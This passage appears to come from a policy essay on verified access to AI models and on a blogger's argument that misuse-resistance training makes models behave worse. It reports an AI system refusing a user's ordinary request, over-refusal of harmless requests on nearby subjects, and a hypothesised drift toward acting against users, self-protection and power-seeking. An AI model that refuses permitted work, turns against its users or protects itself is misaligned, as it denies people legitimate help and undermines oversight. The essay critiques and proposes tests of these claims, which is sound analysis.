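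The people excluded by verification may lose the most. In the example, 40% of legitimate users, or 39,600 people, have no credential to show. They might be students like those in the competition, independent researchers, or volunteers who maintain free software. Those who don't belong to an organisation would get little help from a programme for organisations.

Verification also makes people without a credential look more suspicious. That group contains 39,600 legitimate users and 995 malicious ones, so the malicious share rises from 1% to about 2.5% once credentialed users are counted separately. A filter that refuses when the share exceeds 2% would have answered them before the programme existed and would refuse them now. Developers could avoid this by keeping the default rules unchanged when they introduce verified access, instead of treating the lack of a credential as a warning sign.

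A faster, less thorough check would reduce the delay and exclude fewer people, but let more malicious users through. The example suggests this can be worthwhile. If 5% of malicious users could get a credential instead of 0.5%, they would still make up less than 0.1% of credential holders. Quick checks could be enough for moderately risky help, such as analysing malicious software, with slower checks for anything that could contribute to mass casualties.

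Even a thorough check confirms only who a user is, which is an imperfect guide to what they intend. A genuine laboratory employee can still misuse the access, and someone else can steal the account. Verified users therefore still need some safeguards, and Anthropic describes its life-science programme as making safeguards more permissive rather than removing them.

### Whether safeguards make models behave worse

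Verification is meant to exempt legitimate users from safeguards that still apply to everyone else. Simeon Campos wants to remove most safeguards on cybersecurity. Campos, posting as simeon_c (2026), argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that training a model to resist misuse can make it behave badly towards ordinary users.

The title refers to an incident in which an AI system in effect told Campos's cofounder, Davidad, that it would not do what he wanted. Campos first described this on Substack, in a post about a "Kafkaian agent swarm". The later post, from 22 November 2026, gives almost no details of what happened and concentrates on a possible cause. The argument has four premises:

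1. To withstand persistent and skilled attempts at misuse, a model needs a level of suspicion that no human has.
2. Training can't confine this suspicion to harmful requests, so it spreads to legitimate work on nearby subjects.
3. In those subjects the model does more than refuse. It starts to act against its user, and may try to protect itself or gain power.
4. Skilled attackers get round cybersecurity safeguards anyway, so the safeguards may do more harm than they prevent.

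Campos tentatively concludes that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that stop an agent mid-task. For biology, they should keep the separate classifiers but remove the safeguards trained into the model itself. Campos accepts that this would help unskilled attackers, but expects law-abiding companies to gain more from better defences.

The second premise has some support. Xue and colleagues showed that refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests on the same subjects, and the students in the cyber defence competition met what looks like the same problem. But those studies measured refusals. A model that wrongly declines to explain a piece of malicious code has misclassified the request, and a shortcut learned from its training data is enough to explain the error. The third premise is a much stronger claim, and Campos supports it mainly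 with the incident and an analogy to human trauma.

simeon_c proposes three kinds of study to test the argument, but the post reports no results from any of them. In one, researchers would give a model a range of tasks, from those close to cybersecurity to those with no connection to it, and measure how often it acts against the user. Campos predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity. Such a rise would fit the argument, but it wouldn't show that safeguards were the cause. Security tasks often involve breaking into things and avoiding detection, so a model with no safeguards might also behave worse on them.

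In another proposal, Campos asks OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate what fraction of recent serious cyber incidents involved their models. Campos would double that figure to estimate the share for all closed models and, if the result exceeded half, remove the cybersecurity safeguards trained into them. This test is flawed because it leaves out the attacks that the safeguards prevented. If closed models were involved in 60 of 100 serious attacks, but the safeguards had stopped another 500, Campos's rule would call for removing the safeguards even though they were preventing most of the harm.

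The most informative proposal is to compare models with different amounts of safety training, each combined with filters ranging from none to very strict. This could separate the effects of training from those of filtering. Campos suspects that filters alone might make a model paranoid, because a flagged agent gets shut down. But a filter added after training can't change the model's weights, so any effect would have to come from what the model has learned or inferred about the filter, or from earlier training that included it.

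Anthropic could test this part of the argument by comparing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different classifiers. If Fable 5 acted against its users more often than Mythos 5 did in the same security tasks, the classifiers would be the likely cause. If both did so equally often, that would rule out the classifiers as the cause, but testing the effect of the safety training would still require a version of the model trained without it.
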